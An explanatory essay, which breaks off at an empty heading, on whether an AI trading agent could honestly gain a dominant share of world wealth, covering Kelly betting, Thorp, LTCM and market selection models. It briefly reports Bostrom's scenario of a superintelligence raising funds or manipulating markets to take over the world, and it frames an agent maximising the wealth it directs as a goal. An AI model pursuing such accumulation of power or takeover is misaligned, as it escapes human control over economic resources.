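# Honest trading as a route to dominant wealth for AI agents: forecasting, compounding and their limits

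## How better forecasts become wealth

Investors can make money by forecasting better than the rest of the market. A trader who expects a company to earn more than other investors expect can buy its shares, wait for the results and sell at a higher price. If such forecasts pay off on average and the trader reinvests the profits, the trader's capital grows faster than other people's and becomes a rising share of total wealth. Several writers on artificial intelligence have suggested that an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking actions on its own, could take this process much further than any human investor has. It might forecast so much better than everyone else that it ended up directing a large part of the world's wealth, without lying, stealing or breaking a law.

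"Honest" has a narrow meaning in this claim. The agent does not deceive the people it trades with or steal money or data. It does not trade on inside information, which is non-public information that would matter to the price and that the law forbids certain people to trade on. It also does not manipulate prices, for instance by spreading rumours or placing orders it means to cancel. It may study public facts as much as it likes and keep its conclusions private. The restriction needs stating because many people who have written about AI and money do not apply it.

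### Where the idea comes from

Tim Tyler set out an early version of this idea in *The Awakening Marketplace*, an undated essay whose latest figures are from 2007. He asked which practical problem would first drive someone to build a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at nearly everything, and proposed the stock market as a candidate alongside internet search and state security. In his "super trader scenario", human and machine traders form a network, the machine portion grows, and eventually a very capable system spread over many countries does most of the work of allocating capital. He cited as a precedent the mathematician James Simons, who earned an estimated $1.5 billion in 2005, $1.7 billion in 2006 and $2.8 billion in 2007 by trading with computers. This is good evidence that computers can make a person rich but rather weak evidence about dominance, because the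 total of $6 billion is roughly a thousandth of one per cent of the $518 trillion of personal wealth that UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* records for the end of 2025. Tyler also doubted that wealth was a good goal to give a machine, since a machine that valued money for its own sake might take over the World Bank and print dollars.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives honest trading a small part. Bostrom lists six "superpowers", abilities in which a machine would substantially exceed the rest of civilisation combined. One is economic productivity, which *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes as making money to spend on taking over the world. In his takeover scenario, the machine may raise funds legally or illegally to buy computing power, data and human help. He also mentions gaining power directly through financial markets, but by subtly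 manipulating them, and he adds that this may be needlessly slow. In The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek put "outsmarting financial markets" first among the feats one can imagine of a superhuman machine, but they did not explain how it would do this.

The phrase "financial singularity" first meant nearly the opposite of one trader dominating the market. In the World Economic Forum's *What is the financial singularity, and will it ever happen?* (2015), the economist Robert Shiller used it for an imagined state in which so many clever people and computers study the markets that every price is correct and nobody can beat them. Hilpisch traces the phrase to Shiller in O'Reilly's *Financial Singularity*, the last chapter of *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, but describes a race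 to build an "artificial financial intelligence", with a great deal of wealth at stake and no certainty about whether a few people or everyone will benefit. VentureBeat's *AI powered trading raises new questions* comes closest to the claim at issue with its "stock market singularity", in which a single fund with proprietary AI gains an advantage over all other investors. Shiller's version and VentureBeat's cannot both hold, because traders who all have the same excellent forecasts have no advantage over one another. For the claim to hold, one agent must be well ahead of the others and stay there.

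The boldest estimate comes from an online discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broadly human-level abilities. One commenter suggested, without giving evidence, that an AGI drawing on many sources could make 2% a day by anticipating other traders' moves. Another participant accepted the figure for a small account but doubted it for a large one, because only so many shares are on sale at a mistaken price and buying them corrects the mistake. The reply was that a hedge fund cannot double its brainpower at will, whereas a machine can run more copies of itself to look for more mistakes. The key question seems to be whether the number of separate opportunities can grow as fast as the capital that needs them. One of the examples offered was an AGI that uses data held by Google, Facebook or a US intelligence agency to learn how patients in a drug trial are faring, but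 this does not support the claim for honest trading.

### Prices, edge and leverage

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future payouts. In Shiller's idealised market, its price equals the expected present value of those payouts, which is the total investors expect to receive, with late or uncertain payments counted for less. The price is therefore a discounted forecast, and it changes when traders with new information buy or sell. For this reason, Hall describes markets as mechanisms for processing information in *Monsters in the deep?*, a 2024 speech for the Bank of England. He argues that neural networks, the kind of program behind recent advances in AI, could in theory become "deep trading agents" that choose and carry out their own strategies.

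Suppose a contract pays $100 if regulators approve a certain drug and nothing if they refuse, and that it sells for $50. Leaving interest and risk aside, that price implies a 50% chance of approval. An agent with better models correctly estimates the chance at 55%. If it buys 100 such contracts, it can expect to gain $50 on 55 of them and lose $50 on the other 45, for a profit of $500, or $5 per contract. This $5 is the agent's edge, the average profit per unit traded that it can expect, before trading costs, because its forecast is better than the one built into the price. The edge depends on the difference between the two forecasts, so if the true chance were 50%, an agent that knew this exactly would still have no edge.

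Shiller recounts an old argument by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz that some traders must always have an edge. They pointed out that prices become accurate only because informed traders work to make them so, and that those traders would stop working if prices were already perfect. Markets must therefore stay wrong by enough to pay for the research. This implies very little about the size of the edge, and Shiller observes that a vanishingly small one might be enough to keep the computers running. He thinks the singularity is remote because stories drive real markets, and other investors have to take them into account even though many are crazy. This is encouraging up to a point for an agent looking for mispriced assets, but the agent would have to forecast the stories as well as the profits, or be patient enough to wait until the stories lose their influence.

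A high return does not by itself prove an edge, because it may come from taking more market risk. Suppose cash pays 4% in a year when the stock market returns 12%, and a fund whose holdings swing 1.25 times as much as the market returns 18%. The 1.25 is the fund's beta, which measures its market exposure. Anyone bearing that much market risk would have earned 14%, the 4% on cash plus 1.25 times the market's extra 8%. The fund's other 4 points are its alpha, the return left after subtracting what the portfolio earned by bearing common market risks. In a single year, even alpha may be luck. In a paper that Shiller cites, Andrea Frazzini, David Kabiller and Lasse Pedersen concluded that Warren Buffett's alpha was not significantly positive once they allowed for some lesser-known risks in his portfolio. Shiller was not convinced that this ruled out skill, which might lie in knowing when to drop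 one method and devise another.

For an agent trying to increase its share of the world's wealth, alpha (return beyond what market exposure provides) matters more than beta (market exposure). Everyone who holds the market earns the market's return, so market exposure raises the agent's share only if the agent saves more of that return or takes more risk than other owners do.

The usual way to take more risk is leverage, which means borrowing or using derivatives to hold positions larger than one's own capital. An agent with $10 million that borrows another $20 million at 5% can hold $30 million of assets. If the assets rise 10%, it gains $3 million and pays $1 million in interest, a 20% return on its own money. If they fall 10%, it loses 40%, and if they fall 30%, it has nothing left. Leverage only multiplies an edge the agent already has, and an agent that bets too much can go broke even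 with a real edge.

### Who owns what an agent earns

An AI system cannot at present own the proceeds, a point that American courts and legislatures have both touched on. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Millett (2025) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that a machine cannot be an author under copyright law. According to the law firm Skadden's *Appellate Court Affirms Human Authorship Requirement for Copyrighting AI-Generated Works* (2025), the court reasoned in part that copyright ownership presupposes the capacity to hold property, which a machine lacks. The court was interpreting one statute, so its decision is hardly a general ruling on whether machines can own money.

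State legislators have been more direct. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws denying AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed theirs between 2022 and 2024, and Oklahoma's House approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Ohio's H.B. 469 would prohibit AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025).

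The gains therefore belong to the person or company whose account the agent trades, so "the agent's wealth" can only mean wealth it directs. This arrangement no longer requires a hedge fund, as the brokerage Robinhood plans to let customers connect their own AI agents to its platform, according to a notice in InvestmentNews' *Hong Kong dethrones Switzerland as the world's top wealth hub* (2026).

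The wealth an agent directs can also grow faster than its profits, because other people may give it their savings to manage. Numerai, a hedge fund that combines predictions from thousands of outside data scientists, said in 2017 that it wanted to let any AI "control capital in the economy", and listed monopolies of intelligence, data and money as successive steps of its plan. Numerai's *Rogue Machine Intelligence and A New Kind of Hedge Fund* claimed that a fund with $10 million earning 20% a year could reach $1 billion in five years. Compounding alone would bring it to about $25 million, so nearly all the rest would have to come from new clients. The claim is the fund's own advertising, but funds can grow this way. However, clients can also withdraw their money, and they tend to do so after losses.

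### How long it would take

An agent's wealth share is its wealth divided by all household wealth in the world. Its wealth is dominant when that share is large enough for the agent to decide what major parts of an economy do. There is no sharp threshold, so 1%, 10% and 50% can serve as markers. The four wealth bands in UBS's report add up to about $518 trillion, which puts the markers at roughly $5 trillion, $52 trillion and $259 trillion. For comparison, the people of the Middle East and South Africa hold 1.4% of the total, those of Southeast Asia 11.5%, and those of the United States and Greater China together 54%.

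The time needed to reach a given share follows from two growth rates. Both are log growth rates, the average yearly change in the logarithm of wealth, which is the right measure of compounding because gains and losses multiply. (A gain of 50% followed by a loss of 50% averages zero and leaves an investor 25% poorer.) Let the agent's wealth grow at rate g_A and everyone else's at rate g_W. The ratio of the agent's wealth to everyone else's then grows at g_A − g_W. If s is the agent's wealth share, that ratio equals s/(1 − s), the share expressed as odds. Going from a starting share s₀ to a target share s₁ therefore takes

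T = ln[ (s₁/(1 − s₁)) ÷ (s₀/(1 − s₀)) ] ÷ (g_A − g_W) years.

If an agent starts with $10 million, the ratio of its wealth to everyone else's is about 1 to 52 million. At a 10% share, the ratio is 1 to 9, which is 5.75 million times higher. The natural logarithm of 5.75 million is 15.6. Dividing 15.6 by a gap in growth rates of 0.30 a year gives 52 years to reach a 10% share, and a gap of 0.20 gives 78 years.

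| Target wealth share | Gap of 0.10 a year | Gap of 0.20 a year | Gap of 0.30 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 132 years | 66 years | 44 years |
| 10% | 156 years | 78 years | 52 years |
| 50% | 178 years | 89 years | 59 years |

The estimate of world wealth has little effect on the results. UBS's total covers 56 markets with over 92% of global wealth, and adding the rest would lengthen the wait by a few months. Starting capital matters more. At a gap of 0.30, an agent that started with $1 billion instead of $10 million would reach 10% about 15 years sooner. The agent's share would also be too small to notice for most of the climb. Starting from $10 million, it would still direct less than a thousandth of one per cent of the world's wealth after twenty years at that gap, but it would take only seven years to go from 10% to 50%.

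The return an agent needs to sustain a gap of 0.30 depends on how fast everyone else's wealth grows. UBS estimates that personal wealth grew by 4.2% in 2023, 4.6% in 2024 and 10.8% in 2025, though a weak dollar inflated the last figure. InvestmentNews reports that the Boston Consulting Group expects financial wealth, which excludes houses and other real assets, to grow by 7% a year to 2030. If the world's wealth grows at 7% a year, the agent would have to earn about 44% a year after costs and taxes for a gap of 0.30, and about 31% for a gap of 0.20. It would have to do so for decades, with its owner withdrawing nothing.

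At 2% a day, money grows by a factor of 141 over 250 trading days, so $1 million becomes $141 million after one year, $20 billion after two and $2.8 trillion after three. If the world's household wealth again grows at 7% a year, then by the formula the agent would hold more than 10% of it after about three years and eight months.

The arithmetic is sound in both cases, so any failure must come from the assumption that the gap stays constant as the capital grows. The slow path works only if rivals don't copy the agent's edge for half a century, the agent is never ruined by a run of bets, and governments let it continue. The fast path gives rivals and governments little time to react, but in the third year alone the agent would have to make about $2.8 trillion in profit from the markets, and the other traders may not have that much to lose.

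## Thorp and Long-Term Capital Management: how much to bet

An agent with an edge must still decide how much of its wealth to stake on each forecast. Its wealth grows slowly if it stakes too little, but if it stakes too much, it can lose nearly everything even though its forecasts are right on average. J. L. Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 which stake makes wealth grow fastest, and the mathematician Edward Thorp used Kelly's rule first in casinos and then for decades in a hedge fund. Long-Term Capital Management, a fund that made similar trades with far more borrowed money, lost more than 90% of its owners' capital within nine months in 1998.

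### The Kelly bet

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before anyone else knows them. The teams are evenly matched, so he can still bet at even money. He isn't honest, but the same mathematics applies to anyone whose probabilities are better than those the odds imply. If the wire is always right, he should bet everything on each game and double his money every time. If it is sometimes wrong, betting everything still gives the highest expected wealth, but he will eventually get a wrong message and lose it all.

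Kelly therefore had the gambler stake a fixed fraction f of his wealth each time. Suppose he wins an even-money bet with probability 0.6. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so his log growth rate per bet is

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The slope of this function is 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f). It equals zero when 0.6(1 − f) = 0.4(1 + f), which gives f = 0.2. This is the Kelly bet, the fraction of wealth that maximises the log growth rate. At a 20% stake, growth is 0.6 × 0.1823 − 0.4 × 0.2231 = 0.0201, or about 2.0% per bet, so wealth doubles in about 34 bets. For any even-money bet, the Kelly bet is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. The drug-approval contract was an even-money bet with a 55% chance of winning, so an agent should have put 10% of its wealth into it.

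| Stake | Log growth per bet | $1 after 60 wins and 40 losses | Mean value of $1 after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $4.50 | $7.24 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $7.49 | $50.50 |
| 30% | 1.5% | $4.37 | $339 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $0.78 | $2,200 |
| 50% | −3.4% | $0.03 | $13,781 |
| 100% | no growth after any loss | $0 | $83 million |

Growth falls to zero at a stake of about 39%, because recovering from a percentage loss takes a larger percentage gain. With any larger stake, a gambler's wealth sinks towards zero with probability one if he keeps playing, even though every bet is in his favour. He never loses everything, since he always holds something back, but *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) reasonably counts this as ruin too. The mean in the last column keeps rising because a few extremely lucky gamblers end up with almost all the money.

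### From blackjack to Princeton Newport Partners

Thorp heard about Kelly's paper from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, at MIT in 1960. Thorp had just worked out how to beat casinos at blackjack by tracking the cards already dealt. A card counter's edge changes as the deck runs down, so he needs a rule for how much to bet. Thorp used Kelly's rule, staking a fraction of his capital roughly equal to his expected gain per dollar bet. He staked somewhat less than that because a counter also has to make small bets when the odds are against him and because some hands pay more than even money.

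He then looked for similar bets on Wall Street. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beating the odds* (2017), he lost money at first by following stock tips, then found a way to profit from warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. When a warrant was too expensive relative to the shares, he could buy the shares and sell the warrant short, which meant selling a borrowed warrant and planning to buy it back later. He made money when the mispricing disappeared, and it hardly mattered whether the shares rose or fell. In 1969 he started a fund based on this method, later named Princeton Newport Partners. In one trade in 1983, it bought $330 million of old AT&T shares and sold short $332.5 million of shares in the companies into which AT&T was about to split. The two sides were nearly equivalent, so the gain of less than 1% was close to certain, and under Kelly's rule,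 a bettor should stake as much as possible on a certain gain.

*Efficient Market Hypothesis*, an essay reposted on an investors' forum, puts the fund's return from November 1969 to December 1988 at 19.1% a year before fees and 15.1% after them. RCM Alternatives' *If Ed Thorp was a Legend, What's that Make these guys?* gives 17.7% before fees for the first decade, when the S&P 500 index of large American companies returned 4.6%. The forum essay counts only 3 losing months out of 230, while the Los Angeles Times' *From Blackjack to the Market, He Mainly Loves the Challenge* reported 4 out of 219 in March 1988. These figures probably come from the fund itself, but luck seems unlikely to explain such a steady record over 19 years.

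In August 1988, a federal grand jury indicted five of the fund's partners, but not Thorp, in a racketeering case, as the Los Angeles Times' *Indictment Splits Bicoastal Firm* (1988) reported. The fund began winding down late that year and closed in 1989, though not because of its bets. Thorp carried on with successor partnerships. He put the combined record as of May 1998 at about 20% a year over 28 and a half years, from some 1.25 million separate bets worth $80 billion in total. At that rate, $10,000 becomes about $1.8 million (Thorp's chapter prints $18 million, apparently by mistake). That is excellent for an investor but much too slow for dominance. If the world's wealth grows at 7% a year, an agent that starts with $10 million and earns 20% a year needs about 136 years to reach a 10% share.

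### Continuous returns and the Sharpe ratio

A portfolio of shares does not simply win or lose, so Thorp derived a version of the rule for continuously varying returns. Let m be the portfolio's mean yearly return, r the interest rate on cash and s the standard deviation of the return, which measures how widely it swings around the mean. An investor who puts a fraction f of wealth into the portfolio, with f above 1 if he borrows, has a log growth rate of

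g(f) = r + f(m − r) − f²s²/2.

The middle term is the gain from the edge, which grows in proportion to the stake. The last term is the cost of the swings, which grows with the square of the stake. The slope, m − r − fs², is zero at

f* = (m − r)/s²,

so the Kelly bet equals the mean excess return over cash divided by the variance. Putting this back into the formula gives

g(f*) = r + ½ [(m − r)/s]².

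The quantity in square brackets is the Sharpe ratio, the mean return above cash divided by the standard deviation. The highest possible growth rate above the interest on cash is half the square of the Sharpe ratio, so doubling the ratio quadruples this extra growth. Thorp estimated the S&P 500's Sharpe ratio at one third, from a mean return of 11%, cash at 6% and a standard deviation of 15%. The Kelly bet is then 2.2 times the investor's wealth, which grows at 11.6% a year, compared with 9.9% without borrowing. If the investor must pay 8% to borrow, the Kelly bet falls to 1.3 times his wealth and growth falls to 10%.

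An agent can use the formula to work out how good its forecasts need to be. To outgrow the rest of the world by 0.30 a year when others grow at 7%, it needs a log growth rate of about 0.37. If it can borrow at 4%, a Sharpe ratio of 0.81 is enough. That is surprisingly low compared with Thorp's own record, which implies a Sharpe ratio of about 2. By the formula, Thorp should have held roughly 34 times his actual positions and multiplied his capital ninefold every year. But an event that would have caused a 3% loss on his actual positions would then have wiped him out before he could sell anything. The formula assumes that prices never jump and that investors can adjust their holdings continuously at no cost, but as Thorp points out, the S&P 500 fell 23% in one day in October 1987.

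Most gamblers and investors who follow Kelly's rule stake less than it recommends, often about half. At the full Kelly bet, the edge adds twice as much growth as the swings take away. If the edge adds 2 units and the swings take away 1, the net growth above cash is 1. Halving the stake halves the gain to 1 but cuts the loss from swings to a quarter, which leaves three quarters of the net growth. Doubling the stake raises both to 4, which leaves no growth above cash. Leaving interest aside, Thorp calculates that a full Kelly bettor has a 1 in 2 chance of losing half his starting capital at some point, while a half Kelly bettor has a 1 in 8 chance.

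### Growth as a goal

Kelly used the logarithm because log gains add up over repeated bets, and the law of large numbers then keeps their average close to the expected value. He did not claim that people value money logarithmically. A gambler who follows his rule will eventually, with probability one, get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction and stay ahead. Breiman strengthened this result in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), showing that the rule is essentially the only strategy that is best in the long run, both for the size of the fortune and for the time needed to reach a distant target. The ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the wealth produced by any "essentially different" strategy grows without limit. Thorp explains that a strategy is essentially different if its expected shortfall in log wealth relative to Kelly's keeps growing faster than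 the standard deviation of that shortfall, so departing from the rule for ten bets and then returning to it does not count.

The Kelly bettor's advantage may take a very long time to appear. With a 51% chance of winning, the Kelly bet is 2% of the bankroll. After 10,000 bets, a gambler who stakes 2% has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 1% on the same bets, and it takes 160,000 bets to raise this to 98%. The theorem also assumes that someone will take the other side of ever larger bets. Breiman begins with an infinitely wealthy friend who will match any stake, but real opponents run out of money. When Thorp tested a sports-betting system in Nevada in 1994, he turned $50,000 into $173,000 in 101 days, and he suspected that his winnings had hastened the closure of one small casino.

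The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics but denied that it told anyone how to invest. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a 1979 paper written in words of one syllable, he conceded that the log maximiser would almost surely beat him in the end, but he would still invest according to his own taste for risk. A rule that will very probably come out ahead can still be wrong for a cautious person, to whom the rare cases in which it does badly may matter a great deal. Suppose a person's satisfaction with wealth W is −1/W, so that becoming poor is much worse than missing out on riches. In the bet with a 0.6 chance of winning, this person should stake about 10% rather than the log maximiser's 20%, however many rounds there are. A person who cares only about mean wealth should stake everything every time.

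I think Samuelson is right about people in general, but his objection hardly applies to an agent that wants the largest possible share of wealth in the long run.

The Kelly bet maximizes the growth rate of the ratio of such an agent's wealth to everyone else's. Among several Kelly bettors, the one with the best forecasts pulls ahead. The reply holds only if the agent has no deadline. Thorp gives the example of a gambler who must turn $1 into $1,024 in ten even-money bets and can succeed only by staking everything each time. An agent that wanted the highest expected share of wealth on a fixed date would also bet far more than Kelly's rule allows while it was small, and it would probably go broke.

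### An edge overestimated by half

Kelly's rule requires the true edge, but a trader has only an estimate. In the bet with a 0.6 chance of winning, the true edge is 20 cents per dollar staked. An agent that overestimates it by half believes that the edge is 30 cents and that it wins 65% of the time, so it stakes 30% of its wealth and expects to grow by 4.6% per bet. It actually grows by 1.5%, about the same as a gambler who stakes only 10% and has much smaller swings. If its estimate is twice the true edge, it stakes 40% and stops growing.

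An agent that overestimates its returns bets too much, and underestimating risk as well makes the error worse. Suppose an agent expects a portfolio to earn 9% a year more than cash, but it earns only 6%. If the standard deviation is 20%, the agent invests 2.25 times its wealth in the portfolio when it should invest 1.5 times. Its wealth then grows 3.4% a year faster than cash. It expected 10.1%, and could have had 4.5% with the right bet. If the standard deviation turns out to be 25%, its wealth shrinks by 2.3% a year relative to cash. If the agent had bet half of what it thought was the Kelly bet, its wealth would have grown 4.2% a year faster than cash in the first case and 2.8% in the second.

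Thorp expects errors in this direction to be common. Investors choose methods that did well on past data, and some of those did well by luck. Methods that do work attract other people's capital, which reduces the returns on those methods. He therefore advises investors to assume that the true return is lower than their estimate and to bet less than the formula recommends. An AI agent that sets its own position sizes has the same reasons to be cautious.

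### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) opened in early 1994, and its partners included some of the best-known theorists in finance. Many of its trades resembled Thorp's. In a "convergence trade", it bought one security, sold short a similar but more expensive one, and waited for the gap between their prices to narrow. About 80% of the positions on its balance sheet were in government bonds of the seven largest rich economies, where such gaps are tiny. A trade that earns 0.5% a year on the assets is hardly worth making with one's own money alone, but with leverage of 25 to 1 it earns 12.5% on that money, before borrowing costs.

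The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) gives the official American account. The fund returned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996, and slightly less than 20% in 1997. At the end of 1997, it gave $2.7 billion back to investors, leaving $4.8 billion of capital, but apparently kept its positions as large as before. By the end of August 1998, it held more than $125 billion of assets, over 25 times its capital at the start of the year, so a net loss of 4% on those assets was enough to wipe out that capital. It also had derivatives contracts with a face value of more than $1.4 trillion, although many offset one another.

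On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on part of its debt. Investors around the world sold risky assets and bought the safest and most easily traded ones, and the gaps that LTCM expected to narrow became wider. LTCM's capital had fallen to $4.1 billion by the end of July. It lost another $1.8 billion in August, which left $2.3 billion to support the $125 billion of assets, a ratio of about 54 to 1. As losses continued in September, its lenders demanded more collateral, and LTCM came within days of default.

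On 23 September, fourteen banks and securities firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks and encouraged a deal, but the firms supplied the money. They acted out of self-interest, since some stood to lose $300 million to $500 million each if LTCM defaulted. The deal left the original owners with a 10% stake valued at about $400 million, down from the $4.8 billion their stake was worth in January.

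LTCM appears to have overestimated its edge relative to its risk. When it returned 36% of its capital and kept its positions, it raised its stake per dollar of capital by 56%, even though its returns had just halved. One weaker year does not prove that its edge had shrunk, but under Kelly's rule it is no reason to bet more. The fund had also said that its positions were about as risky as an unleveraged investment in the S&P 500. Thorp estimated the index's volatility at 15% a year, which implies a typical monthly swing of about 4.3%. LTCM lost 44% of its capital in August alone, about ten times that swing.

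The bets were also less independent than the fund assumed in its models. It traded in many countries and markets, but nearly everywhere it was betting that the extra return on risky or hard-to-sell assets would fall. After the Russian default, that extra return rose almost everywhere at once. If an agent spreads its money equally over 25 uncorrelated, equally risky bets, the variance of the whole is one twenty-fifth that of a single bet. If the correlation between the bets then rises from 0 to 0.3, the variance of the whole becomes about eight times as large and the Kelly bet falls to about an eighth of what it was. An agent that had already staked the full Kelly amount now has about eight times the Kelly bet at stake, which is far beyond the point of ruin.

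LTCM could not reduce its bets because its positions were too large to sell. A trader who follows Kelly's rule has to reduce his holdings after a loss. If he has $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, a 1% fall in the assets costs him $1 billion and leaves $3 billion of capital. To get back to 25 to 1, he has to sell $24 billion of assets in a falling market, which cuts his holdings from $99 billion to $75 billion. Some of LTCM's futures positions made up well over 10% of all the outstanding contracts of their kind, and buyers were scarce. Large sales would have caused price impact, in which a trader's own orders move the price against him, and so reduced the value of everything the fund had not yet sold. LTCM's forecasts about the gaps might still have proved right, but it depended on lenders who would not wait. They had accepted very little information about its risks while it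 was making money, and after its near-collapse they tightened their lending terms for other heavily leveraged funds.

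## A model market where the best forecaster ends up with everything

Kelly's gambler and Thorp's investor bet at odds that their own bets do not change. An agent that directed a tenth of the world's wealth would move the prices it traded at, and its winnings would have to come from other traders with limited means. Economists study this situation through the market selection hypothesis, which holds that trading moves wealth from people with poor forecasts to people with good ones until the good forecasters own nearly everything and set the prices. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give a version simple enough to work through by hand. They describe the hypothesis as an old Chicago School argument and say that people often wrongly credit it to Milton Friedman.

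### Betting on two states

Each round of this market ends in either state A or state B. The probability of A is ρ in every round, and the rounds are independent. Traders can buy contracts that pay $1 if A happens and contracts that pay $1 if B happens. Trader i always believes that the probability of A is ρᵢ.

All traders have logarithmic utility, which means that their satisfaction grows with the logarithm of what they spend. Such a trader spends a fixed fraction of his wealth each round and invests the rest. If he puts a fraction x of his investment into A at a price of q, each dollar he invests becomes x/q dollars in state A and (1 − x)/(1 − q) dollars in state B. He therefore chooses x to maximise

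ρᵢ ln(x/q) + (1 − ρᵢ) ln[(1 − x)/(1 − q)].

The slope of this expression is ρᵢ/x − (1 − ρᵢ)/(1 − x), which equals zero when x = ρᵢ. This solution doesn't depend on the price, so a trader who thinks that A has a 60% chance puts 60% of his investment into A whatever its price. This is the Kelly bet in another form. At a price of $0.50, a 60–40 split multiplies his money by 1.2 in state A and by 0.8 in state B, as if he had staked 20% of it on A at even money.

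Suppose the traders have $100 between them and invest all of it. An agent that believes 0.6 owns $10, and the others, who believe 0.5, own $90. The agent puts $6 into A and $4 into B, while the others put $45 into each. That makes $51 on A and $49 on B. Whichever state occurs, the holders of its contracts share the whole $100, so a contract that pays $1 must cost $0.51 for A and $0.49 for B. In general, the price of A is the average of the traders' beliefs weighted by wealth,

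q = r₁ρ₁ + r₂ρ₂ + …,

where rᵢ is trader i's share of the wealth. Here it is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51.

If A happens, the agent receives 6/51 of the $100, or $11.76. If B happens, it receives 4/49, or $8.16.

### Wealth shares as probabilities

Before the round, the ratio of the agent's wealth to the others' was 1 to 9. After A it is 1 to 7.5, which is 1.2 times as high, and after B it is 1 to 11.25, which is 0.8 times as high. Each factor is the agent's probability for the outcome divided by the others', 0.6/0.5 for A and 0.4/0.5 for B. The price cancels out because both sides traded at the same price.

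Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, uses the same factors. A statistician who starts out 10% confident that the chance of A is 0.6 and 90% confident that it is 0.5 would put the chance of A in the next round at 51%, which is also the market price. When A happens, she multiplies her odds on the first hypothesis by 0.6/0.5 and becomes 11.76% confident in it, which is also the agent's new wealth share. The wealth shares and her probabilities stay equal after every round. If one of her hypotheses is true, her probability for it approaches one as evidence accumulates, so the wealth share of a trader with correct beliefs also approaches one, and the price approaches the true chance.

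Let the true chance be 0.6. The logarithm of the wealth ratio then rises on average by

0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.0201

per round. An agent that starts with one millionth of the wealth has to multiply the ratio by a million to own half. The logarithm of a million is 13.8, so this takes about 690 rounds. If the others believe 0.55 instead of 0.5, the gain falls to 0.0051 per round and the agent needs about 2,700 rounds. Halving the others' error makes the wait about four times as long, because the gain depends roughly on the square of the error. Luck also matters a great deal. After 690 rounds, about one such agent in six would still own only half a per cent of the wealth or less, and about one in six would already own 99.5% or more.

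| Agent's wealth share | Price of A | Agent's log growth per round | Others' log growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0% | $0.50 | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| 10% | $0.51 | 1.6% | −0.4% |
| 50% | $0.55 | 0.5% | −1.5% |
| 90% | $0.59 | 0.02% | −2.0% |

The compounding formula for wealth share assumed a constant gap between the agent's growth rate and everyone else's. In this market the gap is constant, at 2.0% per round. The agent's growth nearly stops as it gets rich, because its orders push the price towards the truth. But the others still bet according to their old belief, at prices that differ more and more from it, so they lose faster. The second half of the agent's rise therefore comes mostly from the others getting poorer.

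A round can be any length in the model. With about 15 such rounds a year, the gap would be 0.30 a year, and the agent's share of wealth would grow from a millionth to half in about 46 years. With one round every trading day, this would take less than three years. In either case, everyone would have to stake all of their invested wealth on one new, independent question in every round.

### The survival index

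The traders so far have all been equally patient. A trader's discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight he gives to satisfaction one round later, and a trader with logarithmic utility spends a fraction 1 − β of his wealth each round. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index,

sᵢ = ln βᵢ − I(ρᵢ), where I(ρᵢ) = ρ ln(ρ/ρᵢ) + (1 − ρ) ln[(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρᵢ)].

The relative entropy I(ρᵢ) measures how far a trader's belief is from the truth. It is zero for a correct belief and 0.0201 for a belief of 0.5 when the truth is 0.6, which equals the agent's gain per round. A trader whose index is lower than someone else's vanishes, meaning that his consumption falls towards zero with probability one.

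This result does not require logarithmic utility. Alvaro Sandroni reached a similar conclusion in 2000, and Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, later found the exact condition for a trader to vanish. Traders who fear risk less bet more aggressively, so wealth shares move faster, but the same traders survive in the long run.

Traders with worse forecasts can still win if they spend less of their wealth. Suppose the others spend 1% of their wealth each round and the agent's owner withdraws 3%. The agent's index is ln 0.97 = −0.0305, while the others' is ln 0.99 − 0.0201 = −0.0302. The agent's share of the wealth falls toward zero even though its forecasts are perfect, and the market settles at the wrong price of 0.5. If the owner withdraws almost nothing, the agent gains 0.030 per round on the others and needs only about 460 rounds to reach half the wealth.

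The agent can win without being exactly right if nobody else is exactly right either. If the truth is 0.6 and everyone else believes 0.5, an agent that believes 0.65 still beats them, though it needs about 940 rounds instead of the 690 it would need with the correct belief, and the price then settles at 0.65. An agent that believes 0.7 loses to them, because it makes the same mistake as a bettor who stakes 40% of their wealth when the Kelly bet is 20%.

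When two equally patient traders forecast equally well, neither permanently ends up with everything. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.5, and one trader believes it is 0.4 while the other believes it is 0.6. Their wealth ratio wanders without limit, so each owns nearly everything at some times and nearly nothing at others, and the price swings with their wealth. If their forecasts are instead identical and correct, they keep the wealth ratio they started with. For example, if one company's AI agent started with $1 billion and another's started with $10 million, the first would stay a hundred times richer.

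### Missing markets, growth and death

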